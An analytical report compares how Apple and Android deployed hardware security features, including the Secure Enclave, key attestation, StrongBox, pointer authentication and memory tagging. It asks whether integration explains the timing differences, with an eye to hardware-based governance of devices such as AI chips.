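The day before Apple withdrew the 5c in India, a US judge ordered the company to help the FBI get into a 5c used by one of the attackers in the December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted to try every possible passcode, but iOS imposed delays after wrong guesses and might have erased the data after ten of them. The order required Apple to help the FBI get around these protections, for example with a special version of iOS. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case in March after an outside party found another way in.

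A special version of iOS could work on an iPhone 5c because iOS enforced the limits on passcode guesses. On a phone with a Secure Enclave, the Enclave enforces the delays between guesses, so changing iOS alone would not remove them. It's less clear that an Enclave would have prevented Apple from bypassing the limits, because Apple also writes and signs the Enclave's operating system, sepOS, and in principle might have been able to produce a weaker version of it.

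The dispute also shows why the phones people already use matter more than the newest model. The phone in the best-known legal fight over iPhone security didn't have a Secure Enclave, even though Apple had introduced it more than two years earlier.

### Estimating the share of iPhones with an Enclave

Apple published its total iPhone sales every quarter until 2018, but it did not break them down by model. Any estimate of how many iPhones in use had a Secure Enclave therefore depends on assumptions.

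Adding up the quarterly figures gives sales of about 93 million iPhones in 2011, 136 million in 2012, 153 million in 2013, 193 million in 2014, 232 million in 2015 and 215 million in 2016. The estimate below makes two assumptions:

1. The share of new iPhones with an Enclave was 60% in the last quarter of 2013, when Apple sold 51 million iPhones. It was 75% in 2014, 95% in 2015 and 100% in 2016. These are guesses based on which models were on sale. They leave out the few 5s phones that Apple sold in late September 2013.
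2. Every iPhone stays in use for the same length of time. The main version of the estimate uses three years and the alternative uses four.

At the end of 2015, for example, the iPhones in use under the three-year assumption are the 578 million sold from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 396 million, or 69%, have an Enclave (60% of 51 million, 75% of 193 million and 95% of 232 million).

| End of year | iPhones in use, three-year life | Of these, with an Enclave | Share, three-year life | Share, four-year life |
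|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 482 million | 176 million | 37% | 31% |
| 2015 | 578 million | 396 million | 69% | 55% |
| 2016 | 640 million | 580 million | 91% | 77% |

On either assumption, the share passed half during 2015, about two years after the iPhone 5s went on sale. This result doesn't depend much on the guesses about the sales mix. If the shares of sales for 2013, 2014 and 2015 were only 50%, 65% and 90%, and phones lasted four years, the overall share would still be 50% at the end of 2015.

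Rising sales helped because they meant that more of the phones in use were new, but how long people kept their phones made more difference. If Apple had sold 153 million iPhones a year throughout, the three-year estimate for the end of 2015 would fall only from 69% to 63%.

Apple's January 2016 report of a billion active devices of all kinds provides a rough check on the totals. The estimate puts the number of iPhones at the time between 578 million and 714 million, which leaves roughly 290 to 420 million iPads, Macs and other devices. That's plausible, but it doesn't test the split between iPhone models. Apple has not published the number of iPhones in use by model, so the estimate supports a figure of "about two years" and not much more.

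It also assumes that all phones last equally long. But some owners replace a phone after a year and others pass it on to a relative who uses it for five, so a minority of phones without an Enclave would have stayed in use well after 2016.

### The 2020 revision

Apple kept improving the Secure Enclave, so a count of phones that have one misses the differences between versions. One of the largest changes was to the storage for information that has to survive a restart. The early Enclaves used a simple memory chip with no security features of its own. With the A12 chip in 2018, Apple replaced it with a Secure Storage Component, which has its own read-only code, its own key and a way to detect physical tampering.

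In fall 2020, Apple introduced a second generation of this component with what it calls counter lockboxes, which limit passcode guesses. When someone enters a passcode, the Enclave combines it with its own unique key and sends the result to the storage component. The component adds one to a counter before it checks the result, so an attacker can't avoid the count by cutting the power during the check. If the counter goes over the limit, the component erases the secret that the phone needs to decrypt the owner's data. iOS counted the wrong guesses on the 5c, but here a separate component counts them, and an update can't change that component's basic code.

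Apple made this change partway through the life of some of its chips. AppleInsider's *Apple quietly upgraded the Secure Enclave for older chips in fall 2020* reported that it affected the A12 and A13, which had been in iPhones since 2018 and 2019, and the S5, an Apple Watch chip. The article describes a change to the chips' own designs. But Apple's documentation describes the storage component as a separate device with a private connection to the Enclave, which suggests that Apple may have simply changed that part without redesigning the processor.

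Only products that Apple first released in fall 2020 or later got the improvement. Phones already in use kept the old component and, by Apple's description, so did older models still on sale. A new iPhone 11 bought that December therefore had the earlier version, even though the iPhone 12 had the later one. Apple controlled every part of both phones, but it couldn't upgrade the hardware in existing phones with a software update.

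A flaw in a shared design reaches every device that has it, and Apple's phones share far more of their design than Android phones do. Apple can fix a flaw in sepOS with an update to all the phones it still supports, but it can't fix one in the Enclave's read-only Boot ROM. Since the A13 chip, a separate circuit called the Boot Monitor has measured the sepOS code that the Enclave loads, and the phone ties some of its keys to the result. Apple intends this protection to hold "even with a vulnerability in the Secure Enclave Boot ROM".

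### When outsiders could check

At first, outsiders could not tell what the Secure Enclave was. Apple's launch announcement said only that the phone encrypted fingerprint information and stored it in the Enclave, inside the A7 chip. Three days after the phone went on sale, a security analyst concluded in *Investigating Touch ID and the Secure Enclave* (Rich, 2013) that Apple was probably using Arm's TrustZone and running the protected code on the main processor. Rich called this an educated guess. Five months after the launch, Apple published a security paper that described a separate coprocessor with its own signed software, according to MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document*.

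A server still couldn't use a published description to check a particular phone. Apple took a small step in 2017 with DeviceCheck, part of iOS 11. It lets an app developer's server confirm with Apple that a request came from a real Apple device, and store two bits of data about that device. A developer can use those bits to stop someone from claiming a free trial twice. DeviceCheck doesn't prove that a particular key is in the Enclave.

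That proof became possible in 2020 with App Attest, which Apple introduced in iOS 14. The update supports the iPhone 6s of 2015 and later models, but not the iPhone 5s, 6 or 6 Plus. These first phones with a Secure Enclave therefore never gained the ability to prove to an app developer's server that they had one, though most had probably gone out of use by then.

Apple released the last of these tools, Managed Device Attestation, for employers in September 2022, nine years after the iPhone 5s. App Attest is not meant to identify individual phones, but Managed Device Attestation can confirm details such as the serial number, so an employer can tell whether a laptop or phone requesting access to company files belongs to the company. An export-control agency would need something closer to Managed Device Attestation because it has to know which chip it is checking.

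## How hardware-backed key attestation spread across Android

Android let app developers put keys in secure hardware before Apple did. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) dates the first public interface for this to July 2013, two months before the iPhone 5s went on sale and two years before iOS 9 opened the Secure Enclave to other companies' apps. Proving to a bank that a particular phone had the hardware and had used it was much harder. Google first defined a way to do this in 2016 and first required it in 2017, and the proof still depended on several other companies.

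### Five parties behind one key

A bank's app on a phone that launched with Android 8.0 in 2018 might request a key and a certificate showing that secure hardware holds the key.

Google specifies the certificate's format, and its tests for phone makers check that certificates contain exactly the specified fields. Google also controls the root certificate at the end of the chain.

The chip maker supplies the main processor, including the circuits that keep protected code apart from Android. It also builds in a secret that only the protected code can use.

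The protected code may come from a third company. It consists of a small operating system and a program called Keymaster (KeyMint in newer versions), which creates keys and signs certificates. Google gives phone makers one such operating system, Trusty, for free, while proprietary ones can be expensive, according to XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*. Google's rules allow either. This choice can make it hard to tell who is responsible for a fault. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) reported problems on phones with MediaTek chips, and MediaTek replied that the protected software on those phones came from the phone makers or from suppliers such as Beanpod.

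The phone maker has to make all these parts work together. On a phone of this age, it also has to install the secret key that signs attestation certificates. Google's white paper *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes how Google sent these keys to the manufacturers, which loaded them into phones on the production line.

Finally, the bank's server must check the certificates against Google's current root and revocation list. If it skips this step, the bank gets no benefit from the other four parties' work.

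Android attestation is less centralized than Google's root certificate makes it look. In the newest version, the phone maker supplies the brand and model, and either the phone maker or the maker of the secure chip vouches for the hardware. Google calls its service a "format translator" for manufacturers' claims. A bank checking a phone therefore handles only one format, but it still depends on every manufacturer having done its job properly.

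### From an option to a requirement

Google introduced secure key storage in stages, and usually made each new part optional at first.

| Android version | Year | What changed | Status on new phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2011 | Android stores keys, encrypted with the owner's passcode | Software only |
| 4.1 | 2012 | Android can use secure hardware for keys | Optional |
| 7.0 | 2016 | Key attestation | Attestation optional; secure hardware required on phones with a secure lock screen |
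| 8.0 | 2017 | ID attestation, which confirms a phone's permanent identifiers | Key attestation required on phones with Google Play; ID attestation optional |
| 9 | 2018 | StrongBox | Optional |
| 12 | 2021 | Remote key provisioning, which replaces secret keys from the factory | Optional |
| 13 | 2022 | No change in design | Remote key provisioning required, by Google's announcement |
| 16 | 2025 | Support for factory keys ends | Remote key provisioning only |

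The longest wait was between 2012, when Android could first use secure hardware for keys, and 2016, when that hardware could first be used to prove that a key was stored in it. Meanwhile, Google improved the key store. Willden describes how Android 6.0 let developers restrict a key to particular uses, such as signing but not decrypting, or require a fingerprint each time. These limits made stolen apps and infected phones less dangerous, but a remote server still had no reliable way to check where a key was stored.

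Chip makers and phone makers could not have closed this gap by working faster, because they had no common certificate format to support. Google defined one and, only a year later, made attestation compulsory on new phones with Google Play. Some manufacturers supported it before then. According to Android Developers, phones that launched with Android 7.0 and Google's apps should already have keys that lead to Google's root.

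Android 8.0 also introduced a second kind of proof, ID attestation, in which the hardware confirms a phone's serial number or other permanent identifiers. The factory stores a protected copy of the identifiers, so someone who later replaces the phone's software can't change what the hardware confirms. An employer can use ID attestation to check that it is setting up the right phone. Google "highly recommended" ID attestation but left it optional. An export-control agency would also need proof of a device's identity, but the kind of attestation that Google made compulsory is deliberately anonymous.

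### The exemption for existing models

Google's requirements applied to phones that launched with a given Android version, but not to every phone later updated to it. According to *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, part of the Android Open Source Project's rules for Android 8, a model that had launched with an earlier version did not need a hardware-backed key store unless it had a fingerprint sensor, which required secure hardware. The rules for Android 9 explicitly included key attestation in the exemption.

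Google had little choice, because a software update can't add missing circuits to a phone. A manufacturer that couldn't meet the rule might have withheld the update, leaving its customers with older and less secure software. Attestation was also difficult to add later because phones received their secret signing keys in the factory.

Because of the exemption, Android could not rely on software updates to spread attestation. An exempt phone updated from Android 7 to Android 8 might still be unable to provide hardware-backed attestation to a bank. Shops could also keep selling exempt models. Coverage grew mainly as people replaced old phones with models launched under the new rules.

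Android's key store hides this difference from apps unless they check for it. Blessing and colleagues explain that when an app asks for a hardware-backed key on a phone without the hardware, Android creates one in software and reports no error. This lets one app run on phones from many manufacturers, but it also means a developer can use the right function and get no hardware protection.

No source gives the date when half of all Android phones could supply a hardware attestation, but we can roughly estimate it for phones with Google Play. The estimate rests on three assumptions: sales were steady, every phone lasted three years, and the share of new phones subject to the rule rose evenly from zero in late 2017 to 100% in late 2019, as older models went off sale. The two-year change is a guess based on how long Apple took to stop selling iPhones without a Secure Enclave. On these assumptions,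 half of the phones in use could supply an attestation by early 2020, or by late 2020 if phones lasted four years. If every new phone had met the rule immediately, the dates would be early and late 2019.

The estimate leaves out phones that supported attestation before it was required, so the true date may be earlier. It also leaves out phones without Google Play, whose makers can use their own root certificates or none.

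### Secret keys in the factory

If each phone had its own permanent signing key from the factory, apps could recognize the phone by its certificates and track its owner. Google therefore required manufacturers to share each key among many phones, and suggested at least 100,000 of the same model.

Sharing a key among phones protected privacy but made a leak much more serious. If an attacker extracted the key from one phone, every certificate signed with it became suspect, and Google could not revoke it for that phone alone. Revocation might cut off the other phones' owners from services such as Google Pay, and XDA Developers reported that only a repair by the manufacturer could restore access. Google usually revokes a leaked key within days, but according to Android Developers, the timing depends partly on how many people are affected. A bank may therefore keep accepting certificates signed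 with a leaked key while Google works out how to limit the damage.

Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, announced a replacement called remote key provisioning. It works like this:

1. Each phone creates its own permanent pair of keys inside its secure hardware. The private key never leaves.
2. The factory reads the public key and sends it to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware creates a supply of attestation keys. It signs a request for certificates with the phone's permanent private key.
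4. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates that expire after a short time.
5. Android gives each app a different attestation key, so that two apps can't compare certificates to find out that they are on the same phone. When the supply runs low or the certificates expire, the phone asks for more.

The factory no longer handles any secrets. If an attacker breaks into one phone, Google can revoke that phone's keys without affecting other phones, or stop sending it new keys until its owner installs a fix. In 2022, Bires expected certificates to last up to two months. By August 2026, Google was replacing keys every 14 days.

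This system resembles the operating licenses that CNAS proposes for AI chips in that the hardware needs regular reapproval, but refusal has much milder consequences. A phone that Google refuses to certify keeps working, except that it can no longer be used to prove to outsiders that its keys are safe.

Phones already in use could not switch to remote provisioning because Google needs a public key collected at the factory. When every new phone had to use the system is unclear. Bires and the Android Open Source Project say that Android 13 required it, while Android Developers describes it as optional even under Android 15. Perhaps manufacturers had to include it from Android 13 but could also keep factory keys. Phones that launch with Android 16 have no factory keys, which is consistent with both accounts.

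As of December 1, 2025, 7.5% of Android devices ran Android 16, according to Google figures reported in People Daily's *How millions of Android phone users are left vulnerable to malware* (2026). Some of those had launched with an older version and updated, so less than 7.5% of phones were designed to have no factory keys, more than three years after Google announced remote provisioning as the replacement. Many other phones had remote provisioning but had launched under the earlier rules.

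#### A new root certificate in 2026

Even the bank's server needed an update, because Google changed the root certificate. Bires had warned in March 2022 that this would eventually happen. Phones with remote provisioning began receiving certificates under a new root in February 2026, and by April 10 they used only that one. Phones with factory keys can't switch, so servers have to accept both roots for as long as those phones remain in use.

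Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for companies that manage Android devices, warns that any server without the new root now rejects most modern Android phones. These phones fail the check even though their hardware works and their certificates are valid, because the server's operator hasn't updated its list of trusted roots.

### StrongBox and the cost of a separate chip

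A TEE adds little to the price of a phone because it is a mode of a processor the phone needs anyway. StrongBox costs more because it needs its own processor, storage and random number generator. Google also requires StrongBox's maker to have it certified against a recognized security standard or tested by an accredited laboratory for resistance to highly capable attackers.

Certification can keep costing money after the first phone ships. Google warns that holding all of StrongBox's key-handling software to the strictest European standard would force suppliers to recertify it repeatedly as Android changes. It proposes certifying only a small core that creates and protects the keys, so that suppliers can update the rest freely.

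Google has mostly tried to persuade manufacturers to include StrongBox. In 2021 it formed the Android Ready SE Alliance with makers of secure chips. TechRadar's *Google wants to get digital keys and mobile IDs working on Android* describes a plan to produce ready-made, open-source software for uses such as car keys and driver's licenses. Google's rules for phones launching with Android 12 "strongly recommended" StrongBox, and XDA Developers expected a later version to require it. But Blessing and colleagues confirmed in their own tests that Samsung's Galaxy A15 and A35, released in December 2023 and March 2024, still lacked a secure chip.

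Government identity wallets may give manufacturers a stronger reason to include StrongBox, because European rules call for a high level of protection. However, Germany's wallet requires Android 14 or later and a hardware key store, which can be either a TEE or StrongBox, according to the German interior ministry's *2.5 Mobile Devices*. A wallet that required StrongBox in 2026 would exclude many people with cheaper phones.

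### What Google measured on 600 million devices

Moghimi and colleagues provide the best figures on what Android devices in use contain. Their test program ran inside Play Integrity, a Google service that apps use to check for altered phones and software. From March 5 to May 6, 2024, the program ran on about 600 million devices, for up to a second at a time. It created or imported keys, used them to sign and encrypt random data, and recorded the results and any errors.

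The study sorts devices by memory, which is a rough guide to price. It reports the share with StrongBox, and then the share of the remaining devices with a TEE. Combining the two gives the share with some kind of secure hardware:

| Memory | StrongBox | StrongBox or TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GB or more | 8.7% | 97% |
| More than 5 GB but less than 12 GB | 7.2% | 99% |
| 5 GB or less | 0.2% | 93% |

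By 2024, even cheap Android devices almost always had a TEE. The figures are only an upper limit on how common attestation was, since an old phone can have a TEE without a signing key that chains to Google's root. The sample also includes some televisions and other devices.

StrongBox was still rare six years after Google introduced it. It was becoming more common on new devices, but only 11.5% of those made in 2024 with more than 5 GB of memory had it.

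These numbers conflict with an estimate, cited by Blessing and colleagues, that 45% of Android devices had a secure chip in 2023. This may be because many phones contain such a chip for another purpose, such as payments, but don't offer StrongBox to apps. The study may also have missed some phones. It found no StrongBox on devices with 12 GB or more made before 2021, although Samsung had put a secure processor in its Galaxy S phones in 2020. The lower figures are more relevant to a bank because they count devices on which apps could use StrongBox.

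#### Faults that varied by manufacturer

A phone can have secure hardware that doesn't work correctly. Moghimi and colleagues found that the worst problems were concentrated in particular combinations of chip and Android version. When they excluded groups of devices with unusually many errors, creating or importing a key failed less than 0.02% of the time.

Some of these devices lacked functions that their Android version was supposed to include. Almost 31% of attempts to agree on a shared secret with another party failed. Many failures occurred on phones running Android 12 or 13, across hundreds of chip models from six companies, including Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung. Google had specified the function and Android offered it to apps, but the layer underneath did not support it. On seven chip models from Google and Qualcomm, importing one common type of key into StrongBox seems to have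 failed every time.

Other faults could weaken security without causing an error message. Sixteen chip models from Unisoc sometimes produced invalid signatures that contained long runs of zeros, and Unisoc confirmed this as a vulnerability. Roughly 300,000 of 213 billion signatures had this fault. Several older MediaTek models produced poor random numbers. The most common type of signature on Android uses a fresh random number each time, and an attacker who can predict enough of those numbers can work out the private key.

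Attestation would not reveal these faults to a bank. The certificate records that the key is in a TEE, but it can't show that the TEE's random numbers are any good. Google can revoke certificates when it learns of a flaw, but someone has to find the flaw first. Moghimi and colleagues could find these faults because they had results from a huge number of devices. They recommend stricter tests of the functions that manufacturers provide, which would catch more faults before phones go on sale.

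Fixing the faults also requires cooperation. When the study came out, Google had stopped providing security fixes for versions older than Android 13, and phone makers often don't supply their own for older models. According to People Daily, more than 40% of Android phones in early 2026 ran versions that no longer received Google's critical security updates.

### Few apps ask for proof

Blessing and colleagues studied whether apps use the hardware. They collected 490,119 free apps with at least 10,000 downloads each and searched the code for 64 functions related to storing keys. Of the apps whose developers said they collected sensitive data, 56% did not use Android's secure hardware. Only 5% referred to StrongBox.

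Actual use is probably lower than these figures, because an app can contain code that it never runs. Developers may not know that such code is there, since about 95% of the calls that set up hardware-backed keys were in ready-made components from other companies, such as tools for storing passwords or analyzing customers' behavior.

Attestation was even rarer, with apps requesting it for only about 1% of the keys they created in Android's key store. An earlier scan, from January 2021, found it in five of 112,886 apps. The first result counts keys and the second counts apps, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

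StrongBox's slowness explains some of the reluctance to use it. On a Pixel 8, creating a common type of key pair took 0.2 seconds in software, 1.9 seconds in the TEE and 9.2 seconds in StrongBox. StrongBox encrypted a very small message in about a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for a bank that only needs to protect a short secret, but it is a poor choice for encrypting large files. In the 2026 version of their paper, Blessing and colleagues note that Google now tells developers that StrongBox is "not necessary" for most apps.

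Speed is a weaker explanation for avoiding the TEE, which is fast enough for most apps. Blessing and colleagues emailed 10,000 developers whose apps collected sensitive data but didn't use secure hardware. Only 42 replied, so the answers are only suggestive. Eighteen said their apps didn't need the protection, 14 mentioned old code or wanting to support as many phones as possible, and three mentioned performance.

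*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) found a similar pattern for Play Integrity and its predecessor, SafetyNet, which check the whole phone and can use key attestation to do it. Among 12,847 banking apps, 90% referred to neither service. About three quarters of the rest referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025, three months before the researchers collected the apps.

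Counting apps understates how many people benefit, because a bank with millions of customers counts the same as a little-known game. Many apps also don't need to check phones remotely. Even so, if nine out of ten banking apps don't use Google's main services for checking phones, a shortage of suitable phones can't be the main reason in 2025.

### Which delays mattered most

The longest delay in making outside checking possible came before the requirement, while Google was still deciding what to ask of its partners. Android could use secure hardware for keys in 2012, but Google took four years to define a common proof that a key was held in such hardware, and a fifth to require it. It then took perhaps another year and a half to three years for enough old phones to be replaced that half of those in use could supply the proof. Apple needed a similar time, about two years, to get the Secure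 Enclave into half of all iPhones in use.

This estimate implies that by 2019 or 2020, half of Android phones could prove where a key was stored. App Attest gave iPhones a similar ability in September 2020. Apple's clear lead was in putting separate security processors into its phones. StrongBox is the fairer comparison for those processors, and by that measure Android was still far behind in 2024.

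Cost and optional status help explain why StrongBox spread so slowly. The same phone makers, working with many of the same chip suppliers, put a TEE in nearly every phone and StrongBox in very few, so the number of companies involved can't be the whole explanation. Google required secure hardware, which a TEE could provide cheaply, while StrongBox was optional and expensive. Because StrongBox differed in both respects, the figures can't show which mattered more. However, StrongBox was optional for all devices, yet 8.7% of those with the most memory had it, compared with 0.2% of those with the least, which suggests that cost was important.

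Factory-installed keys made attestation harder to add to existing phones and slower to repair after a leak, but no source estimates how many phones lacked attestation as a result. Although manufacturers had to handle these secret keys for years, Google got attestation onto new phones by making it a condition of shipping Google Play.

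## Whether single-company control explains the difference

Apple moved first on separate security processors and Google on outside checks, so integration can't be an advantage at every stage. The best evidence on where it helps comes from cases where the two sides differ in fewer ways than usual. Arm has published two security features that both Apple and Android's chip makers could adopt. Apple also sold Macs with Intel processors for years, and Google makes its own Android phones, the Pixels.

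### Why integration should help

The usual argument comes from *When is Virtual Virtuous?* (1996), a Harvard Business Review article by the business scholars Henry Chesbrough and David Teece. It distinguishes autonomous innovations, which work without changes elsewhere, from systemic ones, which bring benefits only when several parts change together. A sharper phone screen is mostly autonomous, because a supplier can develop it alone and sell it to any phone maker. Touch ID was systemic, because the sensor, the Secure Enclave and the software that used them were of little use separately.

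Within one company, managers can tell every team to make its change and decide whose budget pays for it. Separate companies have to negotiate, and each has a reason to wait until the others commit. They also find it harder to share tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Chesbrough and Teece conclude that relying on a loose network of partners for innovation "often does more harm than good".

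The theory has limits. Companies can easily share written knowledge, so a good published standard should shrink the advantage of integration. A large company can also coordinate the others. Kippenberger (1997), in a summary also called *When is virtual virtuous?*, gives Intel and Microsoft as examples of companies that invested heavily in their own capabilities, and neither of them made whole PCs. Chesbrough and Teece also discuss the IBM PC, which IBM got to market quickly by buying the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. IBM later lost control of the design. A network of companies can therefore launch a product quickly but struggle to change it quickly afterward. The theory also concerns which companies can coordinate a change, and a company that can do so may not want to.

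### Pointer authentication

A running program keeps addresses in memory that determine which code the processor runs next. An attacker who can overwrite one of these addresses can make the phone run code in an order the programmers never intended. Pointer authentication makes this harder by adding a short signature to each protected address. Apple's *Operating system integrity* explains that the signature sits in bits the address doesn't use, and that the processor checks it before using the address. If the signature is wrong, the program stops.

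Arm announced the feature on October 26, 2016. Brash (2016), in *Armv8-A architecture*, described a "gradual migration" of processors to such additions over several years. Qualcomm (2017), a major maker of Android phone chips, published a white paper on the feature in January 2017, so Android's suppliers knew about it early.

Apple included pointer authentication in the A12 chip in 2018, about two years after Arm announced it, and used it to protect iOS and the built-in apps. Apple was the first company to deploy it, according to its *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. Android phones took more than five years from the announcement. Arm's browser team received its first Android 12 devices with the hardware in January 2022, according to *Enhancing Chromium's Control Flow Integrity with Armv9* (Townsend, 2022). Samsung's Galaxy S22 was one of the first such phones on sale.

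Much of the delay came from the processors. Apple designs its own processor cores to Arm's specification, so it could add pointer authentication as soon as its engineers were ready. Most Android chip makers used cores that Arm had designed, and Arm's mainstream phone cores did not include the feature until the Armv9 generation. Qualcomm had designed its own cores in the past, so waiting for Arm's was partly a choice.

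The software also took a long time. Arm and Google had to change Android's build tools, its cryptography library and the Linux kernel, then the kit that developers use to write apps. Work on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, took more than three years and ended in August 2022. A companion feature, which restricts where a program can jump to, turns off if any component lacks support for it, so engineers had to find ready-made components and rebuild them. The late chips also delayed the software, because engineers had no phones with the necessary chips on which to run Chromium's full set of tests until March 2022.

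Other companies' apps caused trouble too. Google found that some apps used the new instructions incorrectly and would crash, so it turned the protection off for all apps, as the Android Open Source Project's *Disable pointer authentication in app processes* records. Google later reversed that change. According to the note in OmniROM's *Revert "Disable pointer authentication in app processes"*, Android 12 had already shipped with the feature, and Google preferred to contact the app makers rather than weaken security. Apple doesn't control other companies' apps either. Its guide tells developers to turn on pointer authentication for their own apps, so the protection is not automatic on an iPhone.

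### Memory tagging

Memory tagging catches more kinds of memory errors, and catches many of them earlier. Each time a program requests a block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag and returns an address with the same tag. The hardware compares the two whenever the program uses the address. If a bug makes the program run past the end of its block into the next one, the tags don't match and the hardware prevents the access. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so old addresses stop working.

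Google worked on memory tagging with Arm and with chip and phone makers from 2018 (Google, 2023), and Arm published the specification in 2019. This time an Android phone was first. The Pixel 8 went on sale in October 2023, nearly two years before Apple sold any phone with the feature. Brand (2023), of Google's Project Zero security team, welcomed the Pixel 8 as the first production handset on which users could turn on memory tagging.

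On the Pixel 8, memory tagging was an option for developers and was off by default. Other companies were slower. PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that MediaTek's newest high-end chip supported memory tagging but Qualcomm's did not. SamMobile (2026) reported that Samsung had not used it in its phones as of April 2026.

Apple released its version of memory tagging, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It is always on in those models and covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes. Apple says the work took about five years. Its engineers decided that Arm's original design was too weak a defense, partly because the hardware didn't check access to untagged memory. They worked with Arm on a stronger specification, which came out in 2022.

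The way Apple kept the phones fast fits the theory well. Checking tags takes time and chip space. Apple's software already separated large blocks of memory from each other, so the engineers tagged only the smaller blocks that software couldn't protect. Because they knew which blocks iOS would tag, they could predict how many checks the chip would have to make and design it to match. The chip design then led to further changes in the software. A separate chip supplier would have struggled to do this without knowing the plans for the operating system years ahead.

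Apple has an interest in praising its own work, but GrapheneOS, a small project that makes a security-focused version of Android, also thought Apple had done "a very good job" in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*. GrapheneOS is also the best evidence that integration doesn't explain everything, because it makes neither chips nor phones, yet it began using memory tagging across its operating system in October 2023, the month the Pixel 8 came out. Google could have turned the feature on for far more of Android than it did.

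GrapheneOS had an easier job in one respect, because its users choose it for security and will put up with some broken apps. Google has to satisfy hundreds of millions of people who would blame the phone if their apps broke. As of December 2026, Google still used memory tagging for only a small part of Android, and only when owners turned on Advanced Protection Mode, according to *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026).

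### Apple's Intel Macs

During the Intel years, Apple designed most of the Mac apart from the main processor. Intel's processors had no Secure Enclave, so Apple had to supply one in a separate chip. The first, the T1, came in late 2016, three years after the iPhone 5s, in the MacBook Pros that had a Touch Bar, a narrow touchscreen above the keyboard. The later T2, based on the iPhone's A10 chip, was nearly a second computer. It ran its own operating system and also encrypted the Mac's storage.

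The T2 reached the iMac Pro in December 2017, the MacBook Pro in July 2018, and the MacBook Air and Mac mini in November 2018. In March 2019, Apple introduced new iMacs with no Secure Enclave, which it never did with an iPhone after September 2013. The 27-inch iMac got a T2 in August 2020, and Apple replaced the smaller iMac in 2021 with a model that used its own M1 processor. Apple took about four and a half years to get from the first Mac with an Enclave to that last replacement, compared with about two years and five months to stop selling iPhones without one.

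Apple could have put a T2 in every new Mac from 2018, so no other company was holding it back. But the Enclave cost more when Apple didn't control the processor, because it required an additional chip. On an iPhone, it was a small part of a chip Apple was already designing. Once Apple switched Macs to its own processors, every new Mac had an Enclave. Part of the delay was also because Apple updates Macs less regularly than iPhones.

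Even with full control, Apple hasn't put its newest protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, in every Mac. The feature needs an A19 or M5 chip or later, and one participant in GrapheneOS's forum complained that the MacBook Neo, Apple's entry-level laptop, uses the older A18.

### Google's Pixels

Google controls more of a Pixel than of other Android phones because it designs both the phone and the operating system. It introduced its Titan M security chip with the Pixel 3 in October 2018, only two months after Android 9 added StrongBox, and the phone supported StrongBox from the start. The $399 Pixel 3a also had a Titan M, so the chip was not limited to expensive phones. StrongBox was still rare across Android as a whole in 2024.

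Google did this while using Qualcomm's main processors. It needed control over the operating system and the choice of parts in the phone, but didn't need to own every layer. Google also wrote the StrongBox rules, presumably with its own chip in mind, which gave it a head start no other phone maker could have had.

Google has also designed the Pixel's main processor since 2021, which makes the Pixel much more like an iPhone. That helps explain why the Pixel 8 had memory tagging when phones with Qualcomm's chips did not. Yet memory tagging didn't work when the Pixel 11 went on sale in August 2026, even though Google had designed the chip, the phone and the operating system. GrapheneOS wrongly concluded that the hardware was almost certainly missing and accused Google of cutting it to save money. *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026) reported in November that a coming Android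 update added the necessary firmware. Google released the update in December, more than three months after the phone went on sale.

### Price, product range and Touch ID

Apple differs from most Android manufacturers in other ways that could explain its speed. iPhones are expensive, so an extra security component adds relatively little to the price. But few Android devices had StrongBox, even among those with the most memory, so price can't be the whole explanation.

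Apple also releases new iPhones every year and sells only a few models. The yearly cycle can't explain the gap on pointer authentication, because Samsung also releases new Galaxy S phones every year, at similar prices and usually with new chips. The small range is harder to rule out as an explanation. Apple can update most of its phones by changing one or two chips, whereas a typical Android manufacturer sells many models with chips from several suppliers. Google's Pixels don't show whether control or the small range matters, because Google controls more of the phone than other Android manufacturers do and also sells few models.

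Touch ID gave Apple a strong reason to build the Secure Enclave, and from 2014 people also used it to approve payments. Fingerprint sensors had a similar effect on Android, where Google's rules tied them to secure hardware. The first Macs with an Enclave were also the first with Touch ID. But Apple later put the T2 into desktop Macs that had no fingerprint sensor, and added pointer authentication and memory tagging, which customers wouldn't notice when choosing a device. A popular feature can explain why Apple began in 2013, but Apple later added security hardware without one.

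### Where each side led

| Stage | Apple | Android | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' apps can keep keys in secure hardware | 2015 | 2013 | Android, by two years |
| First phone with a separate security processor (for Android, StrongBox) | 2013 | 2018 | Apple, by five years |
| Separate security processor in half of phones in use | About 2015 | Not by 2024 | Apple, by at least eight years |
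| Outsiders can check that a key is in hardware | 2020 | 2016; required on new phones in 2017 | Android, by three to four years |
| Pointer authentication on by default | 2018 | About the start of 2022 | Apple, by just over three years |
| First phone with memory tagging | 2025 | 2023 | Android, by two years |
| Memory tagging on by default | 2025 | Not by December 2026 | Apple, by more than a year |

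Android tended to be ahead when a feature only had to be available to people who wanted it, because one phone maker or chip maker could add it before the others did. Apple was ahead when the feature had to be on for everyone, which requires every layer to work and someone to accept the blame when an app crashes.

Outside checking fits the theory less well. It required five parties on Android, yet Apple introduced it later, probably in part because Apple had less need for it. iOS could rely on the Secure Enclave because Apple had built both, while Google had to find out what other companies had put in their phones. Google's common certificate format also let those companies work separately, as the theory predicts when knowledge is easy to write down. Integration therefore gave Apple no lead in outside checking, the stage that matters most for a governance feature.

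### How much of the gap integration explains

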